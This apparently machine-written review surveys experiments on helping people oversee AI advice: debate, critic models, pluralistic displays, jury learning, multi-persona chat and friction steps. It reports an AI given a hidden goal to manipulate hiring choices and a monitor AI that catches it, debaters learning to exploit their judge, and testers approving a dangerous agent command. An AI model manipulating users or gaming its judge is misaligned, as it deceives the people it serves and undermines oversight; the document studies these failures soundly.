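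In the COVID-19 results, people ended up agreeing with the single adviser in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. As a rough estimate, if they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, about 79% of their decisions would be correct, compared with 70% after a debate. A single adviser would lead to more correct decisions than a debate if it was right more than about 70% of the time. People might also trust a reliable adviser more, which would increase this advantage.

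Debate therefore seems most useful when a reviewer has good reason to doubt the AI's honesty or competence. For routine questions to a good assistant, debate would probably lead to fewer correct decisions, even if it helped reviewers catch more of its errors.

### Two explanations or the source passages

A fair test of a two-sided display should also compare it with the evidence alone. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, with 80 people who each judged 20 claims. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were true. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote either one explanation with a verdict or two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. Both versions drew on the same ten Wikipedia passages, and other participants read only those passages.

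The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict. Discrimination here means how much more often people's decisions matched that verdict when it was right than when it was wrong. The definition is the same for people who did not see the verdict.

| Shown with the claim | Correct where the verdict was right | Correct where the verdict was wrong | Discrimination (points) |
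|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| A case for and a case against | 73% | 56% | 29 |
| Source passages | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| Source passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |

Compared with one explanation, the two-sided version made people much more accurate where ChatGPT was wrong and less accurate where it was right, and both changes were significant. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. At that rate, people would make about 76% of decisions correctly with one explanation and 69% with two. The two-sided version leads to more correct decisions only when the AI is right less than 60% of the time.

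The two-sided version did not do significantly better than the source passages in any comparison. But people took about two and a half minutes per claim to read the passages, compared with one minute for the single explanation. Each group had only 16 people, too few to rank the last three rows.

This comparison suggests that some of the benefit of debate in the story experiments may have come from showing people the relevant passages. The debaters quoted directly from the source, and nobody saw the quotations without the arguments. The technology debates had no verified quotations and a smaller effect, but their questions and judges were also different.

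### Critics and false alarms

OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that critiques program code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors hid subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of those programs. CriticGPT, trained on these ratings, caught far more of the hidden bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

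CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more invented ones. The researchers could adjust the length to choose a balance, but they did not know which balance would help reviewers most. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

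These tests graded critiques, so they don't show how often a false criticism led someone to reject good code. The researchers came closer to measuring this when they ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases concluded that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The critic therefore seems to have led people to real problems, although some reviewers may instead have been persuaded to mark down good answers. In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer didn't think the reported problem justified a much lower rating.

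A critic can also monitor a conversation. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help, such as which of two candidates to hire. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Some participants also had a second, less capable AI that sent them private warnings when it detected manipulation. The warnings cut the manipulative AI's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, but made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to choose correctly when the AI was honest.

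People with the second AI were therefore better at telling good advice from bad. Whether they would make better decisions overall depends on how common manipulation is. If a share $m$ of AIs is manipulative and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the warnings help when

$$35.0\,m > 8.6\,(1-m),$$

which means when $m$ is above about 20%. Manipulation is presumably much rarer than that in ordinary use, so such a critic would have to raise fewer false alarms or watch only decisions where bad advice does far more harm than a needless warning. The 8.6 points may overstate the harm, since people who refused an honest AI access to a folder often offered it the specific files it needed.

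### Arguing against a group's choice

Researchers have mostly tried devil's advocates in groups, where members may keep quiet to avoid conflict. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI argued against the prevailing view. A junior member who disagreed with the group reported feeling less alone. But junior members described the effect on decisions as subtle, and one said it was better to save the energy if the outcome was going to be the same.

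*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much larger effect. In 138 groups of three, members had to choose the best job candidate, and each knew some facts that the others didn't. Without AI, 32.6% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 56.5% of groups with an AI that summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate. The AI was not given the right answer, so it can't have simply steered groups to it.

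The experiment tested all three kinds of help together. Since a group could find the right candidate only by sharing what each member knew, getting quiet members to speak may have mattered more than the counterarguments. A person reviewing an AI answer alone could not benefit from that, so the result is weak evidence for giving that person a devil's advocate.

### Evidence without a recommendation

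The two experiments on evaluative AI had different results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions with evidence for and against an answer than with an AI recommendation. They also relied on the AI less, though underreliance rose slightly. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people given evidence for and against did not make better decisions and took longer. Many engaged with the evidence only superficially. Removing the recommendation can't make people weigh the evidence, and someone in a hurry can simply choose the answer with the longer list of evidence.

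Le and colleagues' system used the "weight of evidence", which measures how strongly a finding favours one possibility. In its usual form, it is

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{hypothesis true})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{hypothesis false})}.$$

Suppose a doctor is checking whether a mole is cancerous. If an irregular border is three times as likely in a cancerous mole as in a benign one, it would score $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If an even colour is half as likely, it would score $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If the two findings are independent, the total is 0.41, which multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.5. A plain list would show one point on each side, making the case look evenly balanced.

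Such scores are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. Software can estimate these from thousands of labelled skin images, but a chat assistant weighing a handful of studies usually has no comparable data. If it made up the weights, they would have the same problems as any other confidence score.

### AI judges

Developers also want to know whether a weaker AI could judge debates in place of people. Experiments with AI judges have had more mixed results, and they don't show whether a display helps human reviewers. In the story task, GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, got 76% right after a debate, 54% with a single adviser and 48% with neither. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. Khan and colleagues did not test either effect in the same way with people.

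When AI models judged the technology debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which may partly explain these results. Carro and colleagues also cite studies of debate as a training method, its original purpose. One found that debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored, but in another the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

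### Making a settled question look open

One objection to all two-sided displays is that they suggest a dispute where none exists. Carro and colleagues' topics included whether astronomers have confirmed any planets outside the solar system. They have, but a reader with no background would have seen two equally confident debaters, each given the same number of words, and could reasonably have concluded that experts disagree.

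Rahman and colleagues' results show who pays for this. The table covers people with mainstream views and is calculated from the study's figures.

| What people heard | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 13% | 43% |
| One adviser arguing for the truth | 9% | 78% |
| One adviser arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 9% |

People who started with a correct belief rarely abandoned it after a debate. They did so only slightly more often than after hearing a truthful adviser, and the difference could be due to chance. But a truthful adviser corrected far more of the people who started out wrong than a debate did. Showing both sides therefore helps a lot when the AI would otherwise have argued for a falsehood, and does some harm when the AI would have been right.

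Defenders of the format reply that readers can see when one case is weaker, and some evidence supports this. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people shown both sides based 42% of their judgements on which side was more convincing. In another 27%, the two explanations gave the same answer. One false claim was that only one genuine sled from *Citizen Kane* had survived to be sold. Even ChatGPT's explanation in support of the claim acknowledged that there was more than one, and readers concluded that the claim was false.

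Readers get that hint only when the AI argues badly for a false claim. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, ChatGPT wrote that he ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth, and some readers believed it. Newer models will probably produce fewer clumsy arguments like the one about the sled.

Experimenters also deliberately remove signs that one side is weaker. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to stick to their assigned positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted to the same answer. They also gave both sides the same word limit, as did Khan and colleagues. These rules make sense in an experiment on persuasion, but in a product they would hide the weakness of one side, which is what a reader most needs to know about a settled question. An interface for factual questions should let the weaker side concede, give it less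 space when it has less evidence, and show how many independent sources support each answer.

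## Showing conflicts of values

Better evidence can show the council member which traffic forecast to believe, but not how much delay to drivers she should accept to prevent an injury. Displays designed for factual uncertainty suit this kind of value conflict poorly because there may be no correct answer to guide her towards. Researchers have proposed showing several reasonable answers, fitting one answer to the reader's priorities, or showing how many people hold each view. So far they have tested the models that would supply these displays more often than the displays themselves. The results give reason for caution because AI characters that all agree can shift people's opinions without offering extra arguments, and models that speak on behalf of different people make those people sound too alike.

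### The choice inside a recommendation

The assistant recommended the lower limit partly because the added safety is worth the longer journeys. Invented figures show what that claim commits her to. Suppose the street is one kilometre long and 10,000 drivers use it each day, all driving at the limit. The trip takes 72 seconds at 50 km/h and 120 seconds at 30 km/h, so the lower limit adds 48 seconds per driver, or about 48,700 hours a year in total. If it prevents six injuries a year, that is about 8,100 extra hours of driving for each injury prevented.

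In half a sentence, and in the same tone as its forecast about side streets, the assistant treats that price as worth paying.

If the change prevents $N$ injuries and takes up $T$ hours, someone who would accept up to $w$ hours per injury prevented should support it when $wN > T$. Research can improve the estimates of $N$ and $T$, but only that person can decide $w$.

| Most driving time she would accept per injury prevented | If the lower limit prevents six injuries | If it prevents two |
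|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours | Keep 50 km/h | Keep 50 km/h |
| 10,000 hours | Lower to 30 km/h | Keep 50 km/h |
| 30,000 hours | Lower to 30 km/h | Lower to 30 km/h |

Only someone who would accept about 10,000 hours needs a better injury forecast. The other two would vote the same way whichever forecast is right, so even an accurate confidence score for the injury figure wouldn't help them.

Some people would reject the calculation itself. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) notes that many philosophers think some values can't be traded off against each other. Someone who believes that children have a right to cross their own street safely won't name a number of hours, and an interface that only asks for a number would leave that position out.

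### Measuring success without a correct answer

Nobody can calculate discrimination for a trade-off between safety and time, so a display for value conflicts has to succeed at something else.

At the least, the reviewer should notice that the answer involves a choice between values. Researchers could test this by asking her which parts of the recommendation would change for someone with different priorities. She should also understand why some people would decide differently. To test that, researchers could have her write out the case for keeping the 50 km/h limit and ask the limit's supporters whether she described their view fairly.

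A person's decision should also follow from their own values. To measure this, researchers could ask people about their priorities, then give some of them a recommendation that fits those priorities and others one that doesn't. If people accept 80% of the recommendations that fit and 75% of those that don't, they are paying little attention to whether the assistant shares their priorities. The five-point gap is like a measure of discrimination, but it uses the person's own values as the standard instead of the correct answer. This standard is looser because a good argument may change someone's priorities, in which case accepting a recommendation that conflicts with their original priorities isn't a mistake. Researchers could ask about priorities again a week later to see whether the change lasted.

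An assistant can temporarily affect people's priorities even if it recommends nothing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas, and to fill in a questionnaire about their own values each time. Some participants discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The models' instructions named no values and prohibited recommendations.

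Immediately after the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal goals, relative to social ones, than people who had read the text. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. Participants' opinions of the assistant did not predict how much they shifted, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the effect.

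A temporary shift isn't necessarily harmful, and the study found no sign that people's advice became more alike. But the council member votes only once, and she might do it straight after talking to the assistant, so the interface could influence her vote even if it doesn't make a recommendation.

An assistant with a fixed moral stance might also affect people's judgements on topics it never discussed with them. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a test of this in which people discuss moral dilemmas with a chatbot that has one of two moral stances, then give their opinions on public policy.

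### Three ways to show the range of views

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of what they call pluralism, and each suggests a different screen for the speed-limit question.

An assistant with Overton pluralism gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The screen could state the forecasts once, with their uncertainty, and then list the positions.

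| Answer | What it puts first | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit to 30 km/h | Preventing injuries | Shorter journeys, all day |
| Lower it only in school hours | Protecting children | Preventing injuries at other times |
| Keep 50 km/h | Shorter journeys | Preventing the injuries that a lower limit would avoid |

An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, collected answers from models trained on different communities' writing and used another model to summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give the range of views by itself. Either system could still produce a smooth paragraph that blurs the positions together, so the layout matters as well as the model.

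With steerable pluralism, the assistant answers from a perspective the user chooses. The council member could say she would accept up to 10,000 hours of driving time per injury prevented. The assistant would reply that she should support the lower limit if it prevents six injuries but not if it prevents two, and that the answer changes at about five (48,700 divided by 10,000).

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a change in the answer doesn't prove that the assistant has followed her priorities. The assistant might write more warmly about drivers and still assume that safety comes first. Unlike most value conflicts, this one allows a check by arithmetic, because anyone who would accept only 5,000 hours should get the answer "keep 50 km/h" under both forecasts.

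Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can also turn into stereotypes, so a specific priority is probably safer than a label such as "progressive". But even a detailed profile may not settle a choice. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people compared their own outlook with AI personas, which are characters that a model is told to speak for. One persona drew on the participant's own past chats and another was its opposite. People found the first much more like themselves on personal questions, but on questions about meaning, some recognised different sides of themselves in both.

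Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as some group of people would give it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* writes this as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and the right side is the share of people in group $g$ who would give it. A screen could show the results of a survey, such as this invented one.

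| Group | Lower to 30 km/h | School hours only | Keep 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who live on the street | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| People who drive through it | 25% | 20% | 55% |
| The whole city | 40% | 20% | 40% |

A chat assistant could meet the definition without showing anyone this table. It would tell 40 of every 100 users to lower the limit and another 40 to keep it, and each of them would see only one confident answer, chosen more or less at random. Users benefit only if the interface shows them the whole breakdown.

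The council member also has to decide which row of the table should count. The residents face the danger, the drivers face the delay, and she may represent both. Proportions show how popular each position is, which an elected politician has reason to care about, but not which position is right.

The figures should come from a real survey wherever possible, because models have reproduced survey answers poorly. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers with survey answers, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In all but one comparison, the training moved the model further from the human answers. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from US answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where zero means identical, while US and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart.

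Those models are now old, but *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) identifies a related problem. A model may describe fairly accurately how opinion is divided, while its separate answers don't follow that division. Having a model play 100 residents and counting their votes may therefore give a worse estimate than asking it for the percentages directly.

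### Choosing a jury

Someone has to decide whose views count when software judges whether online comments are toxic. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that makes a person decide this openly. Such software usually learns from the majority vote of the people who labelled its training examples, so minority views disappear. In the paper's data, two people who rated the same comment disagreed 36% of the time about whether it was toxic.

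The user first chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men, or at least an allocation of four seats to jurors over 65. The software then picks matching people from the 17,280 who rated comments for the data set, and predicts how each would rate the new comment. It works much like a film recommender, combining the comment's text with what it has learned about each person and the groups they belong to.

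Because many different people could fill the same seats, the software draws 100 juries that match the request. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and reports the median jury's average as the verdict. The screen shows how much the verdicts varied across juries, each juror's predicted vote, and how that juror compares with others in the same group.

It also shows the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. If $p_k$ is the number of seats held by group $k$, the software looks for a new allocation $p^*$ that reverses the verdict and keeps

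$$\sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2$$

as small as possible, with the same number of seats in total. In an invented version for the speed limit, residents support the lower limit at 8 out of 10 on average and drivers at 3, and an average above 5 means lowering it. A jury of four residents and eight drivers averages 4.7, so the limit stays at 50 km/h. Giving one driver's seat to a resident raises the average to 5.1 and reverses the decision. The council member would learn that the verdict depends on a single seat, which a bare recommendation would never reveal.

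On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everybody. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used only people's group memberships had an average error of 0.81, so about two thirds of the overall improvement came from information about individuals. An interface that shows a single view for a whole group would hide these differences between its members.

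Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed the 16 juries they could compare. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as high on the moderators' juries as among the original labellers. Using these juries changed 13.6% of decisions on average, mostly on comments that people already disagreed about.

The study shows that people will choose a different jury from the one implicit in the data, and that their choice matters. It doesn't show whether seeing the dissent helps anyone, because the moderators only filled in a form and the researchers calculated the verdicts afterwards. Using the method for speed limits would require many people's ratings of similar proposals, which few councils have.

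The rule for combining the jurors' ratings contains another value choice. Suppose seven jurors would rate life under the lower limit at 8 out of 10 and three would rate it at 2, while all ten would rate the present limit at 5. By the average, the lower limit wins by 6.2 to 5. By the score of the worst-off juror, it loses by 2 to 5. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula that covers both rules and those in between:

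$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},$$

where $u_i$ is juror $i$'s rating. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ rises it gives more weight to the people who do worst. At $\alpha = 2$ the lower limit scores 4.2 and loses. A jury display that shows every juror but hides this rule has only moved the value choice somewhere else.

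Gordon and colleagues also warn that organisations could use a jury's verdict to avoid blame. A council member could likewise tell angry drivers that the jury had decided, even though she chose the jurors.

### Several personas in place of one voice

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue that chat assistants should present several personas at once. They attribute three harms to presenting only one. Users who receive a finished answer skip thinking they would otherwise do. A model's political leanings and its tendency to agree with users narrow what people believe. And a single reply reduces the variety of human cultures and values to the defaults of a few developers.

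Their mock-up puts a question to a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher, and leaves the user to weigh the replies. They take the idea partly from multiplayer games, where each role sees only part of the situation and players can try out an unfamiliar position at little risk. They list eight design choices.

| Design choice | Simpler version | Richer version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of personas | Two, for and against | Many |
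| Difference between them | Similar views | Widely spread views |
| Layout | One after another | Side by side, or one main voice with dissent on request |
| User's control | Pick from prepared sets | Write or edit the personas |
| Change over time | Fixed cast | Personas join, change or leave |
| Labels | Colours or abstract names | Roles, social groups or institutions |
| Weight and order | All equal, or the user decides | The system changes the order as the discussion develops |
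| Who draws up the cast | The user | The system or a community of users |

Ghosh and colleagues argue more convincingly that the harms exist than that their proposal would remedy them. Much of the evidence they review concerns how developers train models, and a model that produces a narrow range of views could do so through four characters as easily as through one. They accept that the harm to cultural variety begins before the interface, but argue that the single voice lets it reach the user. They also admit that researchers know very little about how people use interfaces with several characters over time, and call for direct comparisons with ordinary chatbots.

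The mock-up also suits value conflicts less well than it seems to. A sceptic and an optimist could disagree about whether traffic will move to the side streets while both assume that safety comes first. The council member would learn more from a parent, a bus passenger and a delivery driver, whose priorities differ.

*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) comes closer to this. In its user study, groups discussed the ethics of a technology with AI characters representing care ethics (which stresses relationships and people's needs), duty-based ethics and pragmatic ethics. The researchers varied how often the characters participated, and people found every rate appropriate. This suggests that people were comfortable with the characters, but it doesn't show whether they came to understand a view they had rejected. The groups also had a trained facilitator on hand throughout, which someone using a chatbot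 alone would not.

### When the personas agree

A group of personas can pressure people if they all take the same side. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Everyone heard the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of speakers differed.

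When the agents disagreed with people, those who faced three agents moved about 0.5 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one agent moved slightly away from it. Five agents were not significantly more persuasive than one, perhaps because some people resisted such obvious pressure. When the agents agreed with people, their views became more extreme with five agents than with three, though neither group differed significantly from the group with one agent.

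People who talked to five agents felt more pressure to agree than those who talked to one, but didn't find the arguments noticeably more convincing. One participant compared the agents to a high school clique. In the experiments on factual advice, however, people who saw several AIs agree reported little pressure. The difference may come from the conversation, in which a host told some participants that all the other speakers agreed. The conversation study was also small, and its five-agent group was on average about seven years younger than the others. Younger people seemed easier to influence, which may explain part of the pressure that group felt.

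All the agents in each discussion in this experiment shared one stance, although Ghosh and colleagues describe them as having distinct stances and cite the experiment in support of multi-persona interfaces. The result therefore supports their later warning that a one-sided cast could increase conformity, but it is not evidence that a varied cast broadens anyone's views. In the speed limit example, four personas who all put safety first could put more pressure on the council member than a single assistant would, without giving better reasons.

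### Whether the personas really differ

Asking one model to answer as several different people may not produce several points of view. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven language models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialities and where they had studied. The models answered 100 survey questions as each philosopher might. On a typical question, the variance of the philosophers' answers was 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the models' answers.

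The models also relied on stereotypes. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points. The models predicted answers worst in the philosophy of religion, and also did badly on politics and capital punishment. Readers would most want to see real disagreement on questions like these.

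Part of this narrowing occurs because the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, and a best guess from a profile leaves out whatever the profile doesn't reveal. If 60% of the specialists in a field accept a view, the best guess for each of them is that they accept it, so the answers omit the views of the other 40%. But an interface with one persona per group has the same flaw. Its delivery driver would say what most drivers probably think, and the council member would never hear from drivers who want the lower limit.

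Using models from different companies may not help much. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that groups mixing several model families produced late output no more varied than that of single-family groups. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that mixing models made ideas 15% to 34% more varied in groups where some personas had authority over others, but not in groups of equals. Both studies measured the variety of what models wrote to each other, which is only a rough guide to whether the models would represent different values.

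Personas can also drift out of character during a conversation. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence of significant drift within about eight turns, so a persona that starts as a critic of the lower limit may stop being one.

A council could avoid some of these problems by quoting real people. If residents and drivers have answered a consultation, the interface could quote several of them on each side, including a driver who supports the lower limit. Someone would still have to choose the quotations, but the council member could read the other responses to check whether the selection was fair, which she can't do when the delivery driver is invented.

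### Who decides which views appear

Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people to find the reasonable answers and leaving out those with too little support. If 6% of residents want to close the street to cars altogether, a 5% threshold would include that position and a 10% threshold would exclude it. Neither threshold is neutral. A high threshold favours existing opinion, since a new idea usually starts with few supporters, while a low one can fill the screen with positions the council would never consider.

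Popularity is also a poor test of whether a claim is true. Their definition could count a false belief about traffic as reasonable if enough people held it, although they allow extra restrictions and suggest showing how much support or certainty each answer has. A designer can avoid most of this false balance by showing a range of reasonable answers only for priorities and basing the forecasts on evidence.

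If users choose the personas, Ghosh and colleagues expect them to invite only the disagreement they find comfortable. If the developer chooses, the selection can favour one side even when every position is represented. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), AI personas argued about moral dilemmas, and the liberal and open-minded ones persuaded their opponents more often. Those opponents were also AI models, so people might react differently. Still, designers can't assume that personas given equal space are equally likely to persuade the reader.

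The interface could at least show who chose the positions and which ones it left out. Similarly, Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let anyone try a different one.

### A choice or an answer

Many people ask an assistant for advice because they want it to do some of the work. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the single voice succeeds partly because it requires so little effort from users, and that several personas could tire people or drive them away. Users may also learn to predict what each persona will say and stop reading it. However, participants in an earlier study were happier with differing responses when they wanted advice than when they wanted a fact. Their reaction may depend on the stakes, since few people want several opinions on which film to watch.

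An assistant could first ask the council member how much delay she would accept to prevent an injury, or whether she rejects that way of putting it. It would then make one recommendation, naming the priority behind it and the strongest reason someone else might decide differently. She would get her answer in a few sentences and know which part of it came from her.

The weakness of this design is that few people have a figure for driving time per injury in mind, and the one they give may depend on the examples they see or on where a slider starts. Suggesting 10,000 hours as a typical value could determine her choice as much as the original recommendation did. It would be safer to show the decisions that follow from several figures, as in the table of hours, and let her pick the row she could defend to both the residents and the drivers.

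## Prompting people to check, and choosing what they check

Picking a row from a table of driving hours makes the council member stop and decide something. Designers can add a similar pause to factual answers so that people think or check before accepting them. They can also ask people to check only the answers that seem doubtful. Added steps have reduced overreliance, but they take time and annoy people, who learn to click through steps that come up too often. Asking about fewer answers helps only if software can find the ones that people judge better than the AI does, which it mostly failed to do in the broadest test so far.

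Suppose the assistant gives the council member 100 claims about the city's streets, ten of them wrong, and she has time to check ten. If she picks at random, she will catch one error on average. If the interface made her check 20, she would catch two. If software could rank the claims so that half of the errors fell among her ten, she would catch five, which would take 50 checks at random. A useless ranking would leave her with one error caught on average and a false sense that the other 90 claims are safe.

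### Steps that interrupt a quick decision

Doctors use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requirements such as ruling out an alternative to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied them to AI advice. They suspected that people seldom weigh each explanation an AI gives, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general view of how good it is.

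In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with reasons. The two ordinary versions showed this advice at once. Each of the other three added a step, which was clicking a button to see the advice, choosing a replacement before seeing it and then revising, or waiting 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

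The added steps significantly reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary versions, though people still followed some wrong advice on meals they would have judged better alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably drop the most effective one. The steps also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, even though the second group needed the prompting more.

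A step that reduces overreliance doesn't necessarily help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Whether it does probably depends on what basis it gives them for judging the answer. If the council member writes down "about two injuries a year" and the assistant then says six, the gap gives her a reason to look further. If she has no idea and guesses six, the match will reassure her for no good reason. Even a considered first answer offers limited protection. In the Delft loan experiment, everyone decided before seeing the AI's advice, and people with the dashboard still gave up most of their right answers when the AI disagreed.

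A wait helps only if the reviewer can use the time. Thirty seconds is long enough to study a photograph of a meal but not to find a street's accident records. Showing advice only on request lets people work undisturbed, but it doesn't protect them from wrong advice once they ask. When Shaw and Nave's participants chose to consult the assistant, they usually followed its answer even when it was wrong.

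An interface could also plant an error in an answer and have the reviewer find and fix it before accepting the rest. Because the software records where it planted the error, it could alert her when she misses it, and an employer could estimate how many real errors she misses. But she might stop reading once she found the planted error, and the software would have to remove any she missed. None of these experiments tested whether planted errors make people more careful.

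### Friction at every turn of a chat

People tolerate an extra step before one important decision more easily than one in every exchange. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, studied steps in every exchange. They built six versions of a chatbot on GPT-4o, and 24 people wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each version, on topics such as nuclear power. The participants also wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. After each paragraph, they rated how much the writing felt like their own on a five-point scale.

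| Version | What it imposes | Rise in sense of ownership over an ordinary chatbot (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| User Echo | The user drafts an answer before the model replies | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | The reply is readable only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply disappears 15 seconds after the user reveals it | 1.21 |
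| Less is More | The model writes one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Elenchus | The model replies only with questions | 2.25 |

All six versions increased ownership, but they also increased workload and time. Writing a paragraph with the ordinary chatbot took 3.15 minutes on average, and with Think Multiplier it took more than twice as long. Every version took longer on average than writing the paragraph without any AI, which removes one of the main reasons for using a chatbot. The versions might compare better on a longer document.

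Not all the interfaces improved memory. After a set of arithmetic problems, people recalled about 38% of what they had written when they had used the ordinary chatbot, 78% when they had used Elenchus and 88% when they had written alone. User Echo didn't improve recall. Only Elenchus and Less is More made people significantly better at recognising their own sentences.

Participants put some of the added effort into getting around the rules. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach the 20-word minimum, and another pasted in the model's earlier replies. In the versions that hid the reply, one person became preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas. Others used User Echo's extra turn to state a real position before asking the model to build on it. A step seems to work best when the easiest way to complete it is to do some of the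 thinking.

However, Chen and Gero measured involvement, and their topics called for opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether friction helps people catch errors. A council member who has rewritten "six fewer injuries a year" in her own words will probably remember the claim better and feel that it is her own, whether or not it is true.

A gentler alternative is to show people how they are using the AI without obstructing them. For *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) built a writing tool that shows people, as they type, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. Just four people tried it, and the results suggest only that it made them more aware of how much they were reusing.

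### Clicking through

People have little reason to keep reading requests when they nearly always respond with the same click. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, a careful reviewer spends nearly three hours reading for every dangerous request. Clicking through any one request without reading it is understandable, but it defeats the purpose of asking.

The largest measurement comes from a programming agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with its agent, Claude Code, in an environment set up for the purpose. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 of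 them, or 13.6%, refused the command. (Approving it had no effect.)

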